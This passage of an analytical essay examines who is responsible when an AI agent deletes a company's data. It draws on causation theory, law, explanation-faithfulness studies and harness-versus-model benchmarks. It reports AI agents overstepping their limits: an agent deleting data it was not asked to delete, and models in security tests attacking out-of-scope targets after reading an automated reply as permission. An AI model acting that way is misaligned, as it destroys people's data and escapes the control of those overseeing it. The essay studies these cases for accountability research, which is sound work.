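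Neither measure covers everything people mean by blame. A saboteur who gave the key excessive permissions, hoping for a disaster but expecting only a 5% chance of one, has a degree of blame of 0.05, the same as the harness maker who merely underestimated a risk. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral questions need both.

### Picking out one cause

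People explaining an accident rarely name everything it depended on. They say lightning caused a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Lawyers draw a similar line between causes and mere conditions. Halpern suggests that conditions are much more normal than their alternatives, while causes are often somewhat abnormal.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) uses "normal" to cover what usually happens, what morality or the law requires, what an institution's policies say, and how a machine is supposed to work. A programmer who has seen models make many bad calls may regard another as normal, like oxygen in a fire, and say that the broad key caused the loss. The employee, who expected the agent to clear out temporary files, will find the call abnormal. They can agree on the equation for L and still disagree about "the" cause, because they have different expectations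 of models and keys. Some of those expectations can be checked. If the company's policy required a person to approve every deletion, the harness violated that policy, regardless of what anyone considered normal.

Philosophers of biology have a way to single out a cause that depends less on norms. C. Kenneth Waters, in "Causes That Make a Difference" (2007), asked why biologists give DNA a special role in producing RNA when the cell also needs an enzyme, RNA polymerase, to make it. He answered that, in a bacterium, differences between DNA sequences explain the differences between the RNA molecules, while the polymerase is the same for all of them. James Woodward's "Causation in Biology" (2010) develops the idea of causal specificity. A cause is specific if it has many settings that lead to many different effects, so that fine adjustments give fine control over the effect. A radio's tuning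 dial is specific because each position brings in a different station. The on-off switch is just as necessary for hearing anything, but it is less specific because it has only two positions.

With the harness fixed, tokens are much like the dial. If the model changes one digit, the service deletes vol-205 instead of vol-204. If it writes a different function name, the result is an email instead of a deletion, and if it asks the employee a question, nothing is deleted. The permission gate is closer to the switch, because it usually either lets a call through or stops it. The best causal argument against the token argument is that the tokens select which action takes place, so the model does more than supply raw material for somebody else's action.

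However, the harness is more than a switch. Its maker can connect the name `delete_volume` to a function that archives the volume for thirty days, and the same tokens then have a different effect. The detail in the tokens can also come from the user's request. The employee typed "free up some storage", so the model chose the volume. If the employee had typed "delete vol-204", the model would mostly have copied the number, and a small change in the request would have changed the outcome. The explanation also depends on which cases are compared. Differences in the tokens explain which files survive across many runs of one agent at one company, while differences in harnesses and keys explain which companies lose data when they use the same model and receive the same bad call.

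Ordinary judgments do not follow specificity closely either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to rate the parties in a story about bank hacking from 0 to 100. In one experiment, the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the work and gave directions, and an "agentic tool", which retrieved credentials and made the transfers. Each version of the story had 80 participants.

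| Party | Causality, user asked only for money | Blame, user asked only for money | Causality, user ordered the hacking | Blame, user ordered the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 25.0 | 28.2 | 88.7 | 92.9 |
| Language model | 68.7 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 48.1 |
| Agentic tool | 78.4 | 79.3 | 56.7 | 49.7 |

When the user had asked only for money, participants rated both the language model and the tool as strong causes, but rated the tool significantly higher. When the user had ordered the hacking, the two ratings did not differ significantly. Participants evidently did not think that one component's causal role excluded the other's. The higher rating for the tool only modestly supports the claim that "the harness did it", because the tool in the story acted autonomously, whereas a basic harness just looks up a name and runs a function.

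The user's causality rating also depended on how the story divided up the AI. In an earlier experiment with an undivided AI, the user who asked only for money had a rating of 50.9, roughly double the 25.0 in the table. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across the components. If people also do this outside the laboratory, a detailed technical account of an agent's parts could make its user look less responsible for the same actions.

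Even if every test favours the critics, a defender of the token argument can reasonably reply that something can cause a harm without being to blame for it. Lightning causes fires, and nobody blames it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* makes the related point that a malfunctioning car engine falls short of a standard but is not guilty of a moral wrong. The model's call can likewise be a specific, abnormal and decisive cause of the loss, while it remains an open question whether a model is the kind of thing that can be blamed. But this reply concedes causal responsibility, so a defender who accepts it can no longer say that the deletion had nothing to do with the model.

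### Mechanical execution and human approval

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) describes how a later human act can break the chain between an earlier act and a harm, so that the law no longer treats the earlier person as having caused it. Halpern gives an example based on a 1910 American case. Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. The fire would not have happened without the spill in either version, so the law is applying the rule about intervening acts in addition to the but-for test. A very improbable event can also break the chain.

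A harness that runs every valid call it receives is not a deliberate human actor, and its running a call is not an improbable event, because its maker built it to do that and everyone involved expects it. On Hart and Honoré's approach, then, execution by the harness does not break the causal link between the loss and whatever led to the call. Shah takes a similar view of an agent that wrongly issues a refund. He calls it a "category error" to blame the step that issues the refund, as that step follows mechanically from a decision made one step earlier. This is sound advice about where to look for the decision, but it goes too far if it means that the later step is not a cause at all, since without that step the customer would have received no money.

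Criminal law's doctrine of innocent agency covers people who cause harm through someone else's blameless act. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but a five-year-old child found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the child knew nothing of her plan and was in effect her instrument. Someone who deliberately uses a harness to delete another company's data can hardly have a better excuse than she did, since a harness is even less capable of understanding the plan than the child was.

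The doctrine of innocent agency traces a harm back through an innocent instrument to a guilty person. It does not make the model a culprit, because the model may also be an innocent instrument. If a user tricks an agent into deleting a rival's data, the user is the guilty person, and the harness and probably the model are innocent instruments. There may be no guilty person in the accidental loss of vol-204, and if so, the doctrine does not help to assign responsibility.

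Laypeople judge causation in a similar way. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story ordered the hacking and a single AI carried it out, participants rated the user at 82 for causality and the AI at 62, even though the AI was closer to the harm. When the roles were reversed and an AI told a person to do the hacking, the person scored above 80 and the AI below 60. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little autonomy, but think a human could have refused.

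A person at the permission gate could have refused too, so their approval might break the causal chain in a way that mechanical execution does not. Suppose the harness had shown the employee the call, and the employee knew that vol-204 held the bookings, wanted to get rid of them and clicked yes. That deliberate, informed act would be a strong candidate for breaking the chain. The harness maker and the model developer could say, with some justification, that the employee used their products to delete the bookings.

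Approval in an accident is usually different. The prompt may show only a volume number, and the employee may believe that the volume holds temporary files. Someone who approves under that mistaken belief has not chosen to destroy the bookings, and is more like the careless Bob than the malicious one. The approval replaces the second of the four conditions, because the harness asked this time. The approval has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the degrees for the call, the key and the service don't change. When a second model does the approving, as in the automatic modes of Claude Code and Codex, no human choice at that point breaks the chain.

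Habit further weakens the case for a break in the chain of causation. If employees see the same prompt fifty times a day and almost always click yes, the harness maker should expect them to approve the next one unread. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy London street, a boy threw a stone at the horses, and a policeman was hurt while stopping them. The van's owners argued that the boy's act had broken the chain. The Court of Appeal rejected this because such mischief was likely to happen when someone leaves horses unattended. An employee's habitual approval is at least as predictable as that mischief.

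The formula from Hu and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much difference a prompt makes. In the original case, the harness didn't ask anyone for approval, and the loss was certain. If a prompt would have reached an attentive employee who was sure to refuse, the harness maker's decision to leave it out contributed 1 − 0 = 1. If the employee would have approved 19 out of 20 such prompts without reading them, the loss would probably have happened anyway, and the contribution falls to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. A harness maker could cite that low figure in its defence, but the figure is low because the prompt would have given little protection. A vendor that adds such a prompt and then cites the employee's approval has made the employee the last person to act, but has only slightly reduced the chance of losing the data.

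## Can the model itself be held responsible?

A company that accepts that the model's call helped destroy vol-204 still has to decide whether it makes sense to blame the model or demand compensation from it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains that people usually hold someone responsible only if that person had control over their behaviour, including a choice between alternatives, and knew the relevant facts. Holding them responsible then means either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that others may rightly respond with attitudes such as resentment and praise. Punishment is a formal version of such a response.

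### Control and knowledge

Matthias takes his notion of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Current models respond to reasons fairly well. For example, a model asked to "free up some storage" might emit a call to delete vol-204, a call to list the volumes or a question for the employee. The deletion becomes less likely if the system prompt mentions that vol-204 holds customer bookings. However, irrelevant changes in wording can also change what a model emits.

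It is less clear that the process is the model's own. The developer chose the training, and the harness maker decides which tools the model can call and when it runs. If the harness forces a call to `delete_volume`, the model chooses only which volume to delete. Outside influence doesn't rule out control, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. But adults can notice a bad habit and work on it, while a model's weights usually stay fixed until someone retrains it.

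The model has some of the knowledge that blame requires. It received a definition stating that the tool permanently deletes a volume, and it can explain what that means for a company without a backup. It may not have known what vol-204 held. People would call a new employee in the same position careless for not checking first.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, would reject the comparison. He argues that language models process the form of texts, not their meaning, and do not think or understand. One of his examples is ChatGPT's failure, in early 2023, to name "Laura's mother's only daughter". Newer models can answer such questions, but his claim is about how models arrive at their answers, so better answers alone don't refute it.

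Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms lack the moral understanding needed for accountability because they are not sentient, meaning they feel nothing. On this view, a model could list every consequence of losing the bookings without understanding why losing them would be wrong. There is no agreed test for sentience in a machine, and philosophers disagree about whether moral understanding requires sentience.

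### Explanations and apologies

Models produce fluent reasons for their actions, and often apologies after a failure. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the agent produced text that people called a "confession". *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, points out that before language models existed, anything that could give reasons for its conduct could also be held responsible for it, so nobody had to test for the two abilities separately.

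Suppose the employee types, "Why did you delete the bookings?" The harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the deletion call and the new question. The model then produces an answer one token at a time, just as it produced the call. No step in this procedure looks up a record of why the model produced that call. The harness could even send the same conversation to another company's model, which might well apologise for a call it didn't produce.

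The original model has some access to the causes of its tool call. When it processes the conversation again, it recomputes or reuses its internal values for the earlier text, and those values helped determine the call. It can therefore give an accurate account if that information affects its answer. But the model has also learned from many human apologies and could produce a convincing one without using the information. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that explanations can vary between runs on identical input, so an employee who asks twice may receive two different accounts.

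Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much models' explanations reveal about their decisions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two patients had heart disease. A model answered the first question and explained its answer. A panel of five models then predicted its answer to the second question, with and without the explanation. The score was

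normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the panel is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a score of 0.3. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.365. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

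Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led the whole panel to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, again killing the men. These results suggest that explanations deserve some trust, but the tests cover simple decisions between two options. An explanation of a destructive tool call forty steps into a task could be either more accurate or less accurate.

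Another way to test a model's account is to introduce a known cause and check whether the model reports it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal values for earlier text to represent a particular concept, removed the alteration, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. In the basic version, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, even though the model's intermediate layers showed signs of detecting it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can report such injections accurately but do so inconsistently.

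Investigators can get better evidence by rerunning the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Like Shah, they recommend rerunning the agent from a saved point, here with one thing changed in the history it receives. The restored copy has to behave like the original. In one of their tests, with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, seemingly identical copies diverged from the original run in 20 of 24 cases because the saved state had left out the position of the random number generator.

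*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used reruns to test how well 13 models diagnose other agents' failures. Each model chose one step to replace, and the original agent continued from there. The score was how much the success rate rose compared with reruns that kept the original step. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised it by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, five of which no model repaired. When a model apologizes for a mistake, nobody has tested its diagnosis in this way. The paper also found that GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failed runs but the weakest of five models at intervening in runs as they unfolded. A good explanation after a mistake is therefore poor evidence that the model could have avoided it.

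A sincere human apology usually includes a commitment to act differently. The model keeps no memory between runs, so if it deletes data and promises never to do so again, the promise has no effect on the next session unless someone adds it to the input.

### Punishing a model

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that praise, censure and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Whether any machine could feel shame is disputed, but punishing a model also faces practical obstacles. A model owns nothing, so a fine would take nothing from it. A warning in the prompt that the company will shut the model down may change its output, but the effect is the same whether or not anyone intends to do it.

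Retraining is the closest thing to punishing a model. A developer can penalise wrongful deletions in training, but would adjust a spam filter in much the same way without thinking the filter deserved to suffer. Retraining also affects every customer who uses the retrained model, while the run that destroyed the bookings is already over.

### The responsibility gap

If a machine isn't a suitable target for blame, people normally look for a person who is. Matthias argues that with learning machines, they may not find one. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't, because each controls what they are blamed for. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a great deal. The manufacturer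 could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines for blame to be fair, and calls this the responsibility gap. He considers it unrealistic to give up these machines, so he thinks society must address the gap.

Most language models do not change their weights while customers use them, but Matthias's argument still partly holds, because developers can't tell from the weights which inputs will lead to a deletion. His argument is weaker on what people must foresee to be responsible. The company could have predicted that an agent with a key to every volume might eventually delete the wrong one, even if nobody could have predicted that it would delete vol-204 on a particular day. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but people are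 often held responsible for statistical risks. A haulier who sends out lorries with worn brakes is to blame for a crash, even if he couldn't have known which one would crash.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's responsibility gap into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Closing one may leave another open. For example, the company might establish who was to blame for the broad key but be unable to explain to its customers why the agent selected their bookings.

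In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the question of blame by separating moral agency from responsibility. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features the observer considers. A bare model runs only when a program calls it, so it seems to fail the second condition, but a model and harness running in a loop may meet it. They call such an agent morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any does not.

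A storage agent whose threshold allows no unauthorised deletions would be evil in Floridi and Sanders's technical sense after making one. They would hold it accountable as the source of the harm, which could mean modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, without claiming that it deserved blame. Their account offers a clear way to deal with faulty agents, but calling an agent "evil" in this sense does not settle whether it deserves resentment.

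Floridi later developed the same idea under the phrase "agency without intelligence". He thinks reinforcement learning has produced systems that act successfully and improve without understanding anything. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that ChatGPT did not act alone. A person had to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it, so she attributes the text to a "collaborative agent" whose human part was intelligent. She also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is broad enough to include earthquakes. Floridi's 2023 article partly answers this second objection by distinguishing AI from a sea wave, which has effects but cannot learn to have different ones.

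Van Lier's first objection fits a person editing text in a chat window better than an agent that runs with automatic approval, because her argument gives the human partner the role of supervising the act as it happens. The employee typed only "free up some storage" and reviewed nothing before the deletion. The deployer and the harness maker made important choices beforehand, but they did not supervise the deletion either.

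In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively argues that AI systems could themselves bear responsibility under certain conditions. He compares them with corporations, which pursue goals and affect the world without being human. In his view, a responsible agent must face morally significant choices, be able to make moral judgments about the options, and have the control to choose between them. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has arranged to take on the liability.

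People blame corporations, which have no feelings of their own, so List's comparison counts against requiring sentience. Someone who agrees with Véliz can reply that a corporation includes sentient people who understand its wrongs on its behalf. A model has no such members. Even if sentience is not required, List's conditions would still require evidence that the model can make moral judgments reliably and act on them.

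### Legal personality

The law can give duties to things without minds, but it does not currently treat an AI model as a legal person. A model cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or be sued. Even if the company could sue the model over vol-204 and won, the model would have no money to pay. Admiralty law allows claims against a ship itself, but as a way to reach the owner's valuable property. The closest equivalent here would be seizing the model's weights, which would be a claim on the model developer's property.

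Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. She notes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Giving a model legal status would not by itself provide such an officeholder. In some American states, an AI system can legally run a limited liability company, but the company is the legal person that holds assets and can be sued.

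In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) explain how the law can take an AI system's conduct seriously without making the system a legal person. They distinguish three layers. Status concerns who counts as a legal person and has rights. Attribution concerns whose intent and responsibility the law will recognise in a given act. Governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. When a court attributes an agent's conduct to a company, they write, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They add that the same act might be treated as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

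They propose five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional. The last column applies them to the loss of vol-204.

| Factor | What a court would consider | After "free up some storage" |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The gap between human instructions and the system's behaviour | Wide; the employee never mentioned vol-204 |
| Goal persistence | Whether the system keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles | Weak for one call; stronger if the agent tried another route after a refusal |
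| Inducement of reliance | Whether its makers designed it to win trust | Depends on how the vendor presented it |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct the behaviour | Logs show the call, but not why the model chose that volume |
| Deployment context | The risks of the field and the vulnerability of users | Higher for hospital records than for holiday bookings |

The second factor draws on an experiment in which agents kept to their objective through fifty trials of cascading failures. Persistence is a reasonable sign of purpose, but opacity is a strange one, since a machine with no purpose can also be opaque. Gervais and Nay include opacity because a claim that requires proof of a particular person's intent can fail when nobody can reconstruct the system's behaviour. The factors are therefore partly a guide to when courts should relax that requirement, as well as a measure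 of how purposeful the system was. They are a scholarly proposal, not an established legal test.

### Duties without personhood

"Law-Following AI" (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without having to grant them rights or personhood. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal instructions, even from the people the agents work for. Earlier proposals involved translating a few laws into computer code, but the paper argues that current models can work with laws written in ordinary language.

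Because nobody can sue the system, a legal duty placed on it would mainly serve as a standard. Developers could test agents against it before release, and courts could ask whether an agent did something that would have been illegal for a human. People would still have to enforce the standard by penalising companies or keeping non-compliant agents out of use. The proposal deals better with deliberate lawbreaking than with accidents. An agent designed never to break the criminal law could still delete vol-204 after wrongly identifying its contents as temporary files.

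Model developers already write norms for their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to care about the consequences of its actions and take ownership of its mistakes, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety. Anthropic also describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude and says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has moral status. OpenAI's Model Spec uses less personal language, telling "the assistant" to comply with applicable laws, stay within an agreed scope when acting autonomously, and limit side effects.

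These documents show that developers expect written norms to influence what models do, which fits the evidence that models respond to reasons, but they do not show that a model can deserve blame. Developers use such texts in training, so a norm addressed to the model is also a design specification, and a model that breaks it has departed from its design. A claimant could cite the specification against the developer, since a company that tells its model to limit side effects has evidently foreseen that the model might cause them.

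### Blaming the model as a way to shield companies

Many writers oppose blaming the model because doing so might let others escape responsibility. A company that says "the AI did it" blames something that can't pay damages, and draws attention away from whoever gave the model a key with broad permissions. Gervais and Nay warn that personhood could shift blame away from people who retain meaningful control. Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest this worry is realistic: participants held the user less responsible when the AI in the story was split into several parts. Matthias himself told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

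The token argument can also help companies avoid responsibility. According to Gervais and Nay, if the law treats an AI system's behaviour as legally insignificant, each company can use the system's autonomy as an excuse. Gervais and Nay would treat the behaviour as significant and attribute it to the people and companies behind the system.

A few systems may be impossible to trace to a human. For high-risk agents of this kind, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center suggests liability like that of corporations, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* He pairs this with insurance pools and compensation funds, which would supply the money the agent lacks. The agent that deleted vol-204 had a known deployer and vendor, so the company would gain nothing from this kind of liability.

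Some legal authorities have already rejected attempts to blame the AI itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal dismissed the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) describe the statute as narrow. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was also at fault.

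## Measuring what the model and the harness each contribute

A company that disputes whether it caused a loss needs evidence about which part of the agent changed the outcome. Investigators can test this by replacing one part at a time. They can run two models in the same harness, with the same tasks, tools and settings, or run the same model in two harnesses. Outputs vary from run to run, so they must repeat each task many times and count how often the harm occurs. In the vol-204 case, they might send "free up some storage" to each version of the agent a few hundred times, using copies of the company's volumes.

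### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it responds. The table compares the harnesses at four of the six levels.

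| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness made a large difference at every effort level, but no single figure describes its contribution because the difference varied with effort. Raising the effort from low to max added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter harness, where the score was already close to 100%.

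The better harness mostly preserved work that the model had already done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in tests that use its own settings.

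Many news reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra led by about 55 points, not 92.

### Two models in one harness

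The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how often models took harmful actions that nobody had requested in a simulated security test, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI says the main limitation is that a model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

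The article does not describe the harness. If AISI used the same one throughout, the 22.9-point gap between Astra and Sol measures a difference between the models. Otherwise, it combines the effects of the model and the harness.

The gap between the models may depend on which harness is held fixed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A harness that passed these requests to a person might have prevented some of the attacks. This change would not have affected Sol, because Sol never asked for permission.

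The choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI reports that the order was reversed in one of its own tests, which used difficult or impossible tasks modelled on an earlier incident. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A finding that one model is more careful than another therefore applies to the situations tested, and a company defending itself will probably cite the test that suits it.

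*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for programming agents, offers a cleaner comparison. It ran Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, Codex. Both models passed 97.2% of the matching ability tests, but their attack success rates, the share of attacks that led to harm, differed by 39.3 percentage points. Neither the harness nor a difference in competence can easily explain so large a gap. However, OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model may suit the harness better.

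The test environment can also affect the result. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two versions of Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI said better scaffolding could improve the results, so Sol's failures don't show what it could do in another harness.

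### Harmful actions across harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (2026) measured attack success for 14 combinations of models and harnesses. Changing the harness could alter the rate for the same model more than fourfold. The safest model also depended on the harness. GLM-5.2 did best in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 did best in OpenClaw and Hermes. The agents usually completed their tasks either way, so a deployer who checked only task completion would have missed much of the difference.

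How much a careful harness helps depends on the model. In *V³AST-Bench*, weaker models often caused harm whichever harness they ran in. With stronger models, the same task might lead to harm in one harness but not in another.

Researchers need to compare combinations that share either a model or a harness to separate the effects of the two. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests seven models in OpenClaw and three of them again in their vendors' own harnesses. Its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw and in Claude Code differ only in the harness, whereas comparing Opus in Claude Code with ChatGPT-5.4 in Codex would change both the model and the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives six models largely the same items directly and through three scaffolds, which also allows a comparison of each model with and without a scaffold.

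Average scores can hide much of a harness's effect. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran models on the same 570 cases, three times each, in a harness associated with the model's family and in a general one called Inspect. DeepSeek's success rate was 4.4 points higher in its family's harness, while GLM's was 6.8 points lower. For Qwen, the outcome differed between harnesses in 134 cases, but the net difference was 16, because 75 succeeded only in the family harness and 59 only in Inspect.

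On one group of cases, GLM failed at almost the same rate in both harnesses, but in different ways. In its family's harness, it acted too early in 66% of cases and failed to act in 1%. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. For a storage agent, acting too early could destroy the bookings, while failing to act would leave the disk full.

Harnesses also misinterpret models' requests. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes an editing tool that replaces old text with new. If the old text occurs several times in a file, a simple harness may change every copy when the model's reasoning concerned only one. A safer harness rejects the edit and requires more context. The model could also have avoided the problem by supplying more context, so both the model and the harness contributed to the bad edit.

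### Dividing a harm between model and harness

Suppose an investigator tests all four combinations of a careful or careless model with a careful or careless harness, and measures how often the agent destroys data it should have kept. The rates here are invented.

| | Careful harness | Careless harness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 1% | 6% |
| Careless model | 4% | 30% |

The harm rate is 29 points higher when both the model and the harness are careless than when both are careful. The careless model alone adds 3 points and the careless harness alone adds 5, so adding the two effects would predict a rate of 9%. The other 21 points appear only when both are careless. This could happen if the careless model emits more bad deletions and the careless harness runs them without asking, while a careful harness would have caught most of them.

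The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result in 1953. It considers every order in which the parts could be introduced, and gives each part the average of what it adds. With two parts, there are two orders:

model's share = ½ × [(4 − 1) + (30 − 6)] = 13.5 points

harness's share = ½ × [(6 − 1) + (30 − 4)] = 15.5 points

The careless model adds 3 points if it is introduced first and 24 if the careless harness is already in place. The careless harness adds 5 points if it is introduced first and 26 if the careless model is already in place. In either order, the two contributions add up to the whole rise of 29 points, unlike the degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern propose.

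The harness's share is slightly larger, but this does not mean its maker is more at fault. Each part's share is its separate effect plus half of the 21 points, and the equal split comes from Shapley's rules, not from a measurement of the agent. Either vendor alone could also have prevented most of the harm, since a careful model would have cut the rate from 30% to 6% and a careful harness would have cut it to 4%.

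To judge fault, the investigator would have to ask what each company knew and how easily it could have taken more care. The model developer may have tested its model only in a careful harness and seen a rate of 4%. The harness maker may have tested only with a careful model and seen 6%. Neither test would have revealed the 21 points. The deployer could have discovered them by testing the two products together, but it gets no share in the calculation because the investigator varied only the model and the harness. If one company sold both, it could hardly claim that it had no chance to test them together.

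The shares also depend on which model and harness are chosen as the careful baseline. *HarnessRisk* tested four models on all three of its harnesses, which is the kind of grid this method needs, but someone would still have to choose the baseline, and a vendor would prefer one only slightly better than its own product. The shares divide a rate of harm over many runs, so they don't establish that the harness was 53% responsible for one particular deletion.

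### Finding the failing step in a log

After a single loss, investigators usually start with the agent's log. Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) to test whether language models can identify the cause of a failure from such logs. It contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents share a task. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. At best, the automated methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, and going through it step by step worked better for finding the step.

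*AgenTracer* (2025) trained a smaller model for this task, using logs in which the researchers had corrected steps or deliberately inserted faults. The paper reports that this model did better on Who&When than several larger commercial models. The models in these tests are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. ReplayRCA, the 2026 test, reruns an agent from the suspected step, which checks a diagnosis more directly than comparing it with a human label.

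Even perfect accuracy on Who&When would leave much of the question of responsibility open. Its "agents" are roles such as planner or programmer, which may all use the same model and harness. Searching for one decisive step also favours explanations that appear in the log. In the vol-204 case, the deletion call appears in the log, but the missing permission prompt does not. A reader looking for the first bad step will probably choose the model's call, although a prompt could have saved the volume just as well.

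Human reviewers have to look beyond the log for the same reason. After agents took unauthorised actions during a set of cyber tests, AISI combined automated scanning of 122 runs with expert analysis. It found 19 cases in 10 runs, with 17 of the cases coming from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. A count by model can leave out other causes. OpenAI notes that AISI also identified its own instructions as a possible contributing cause, since they didn't explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

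### Records and who holds them

The company would need records from several organisations to reconstruct how vol-204 was lost. The table covers the case where the company runs the harness itself and uses a model on a vendor's servers.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, including tool definitions and earlier results | What information the model received | Deployer; model vendor |
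| Model version, settings and original tool call | What the model emitted, and how to rerun it | Deployer; model vendor |
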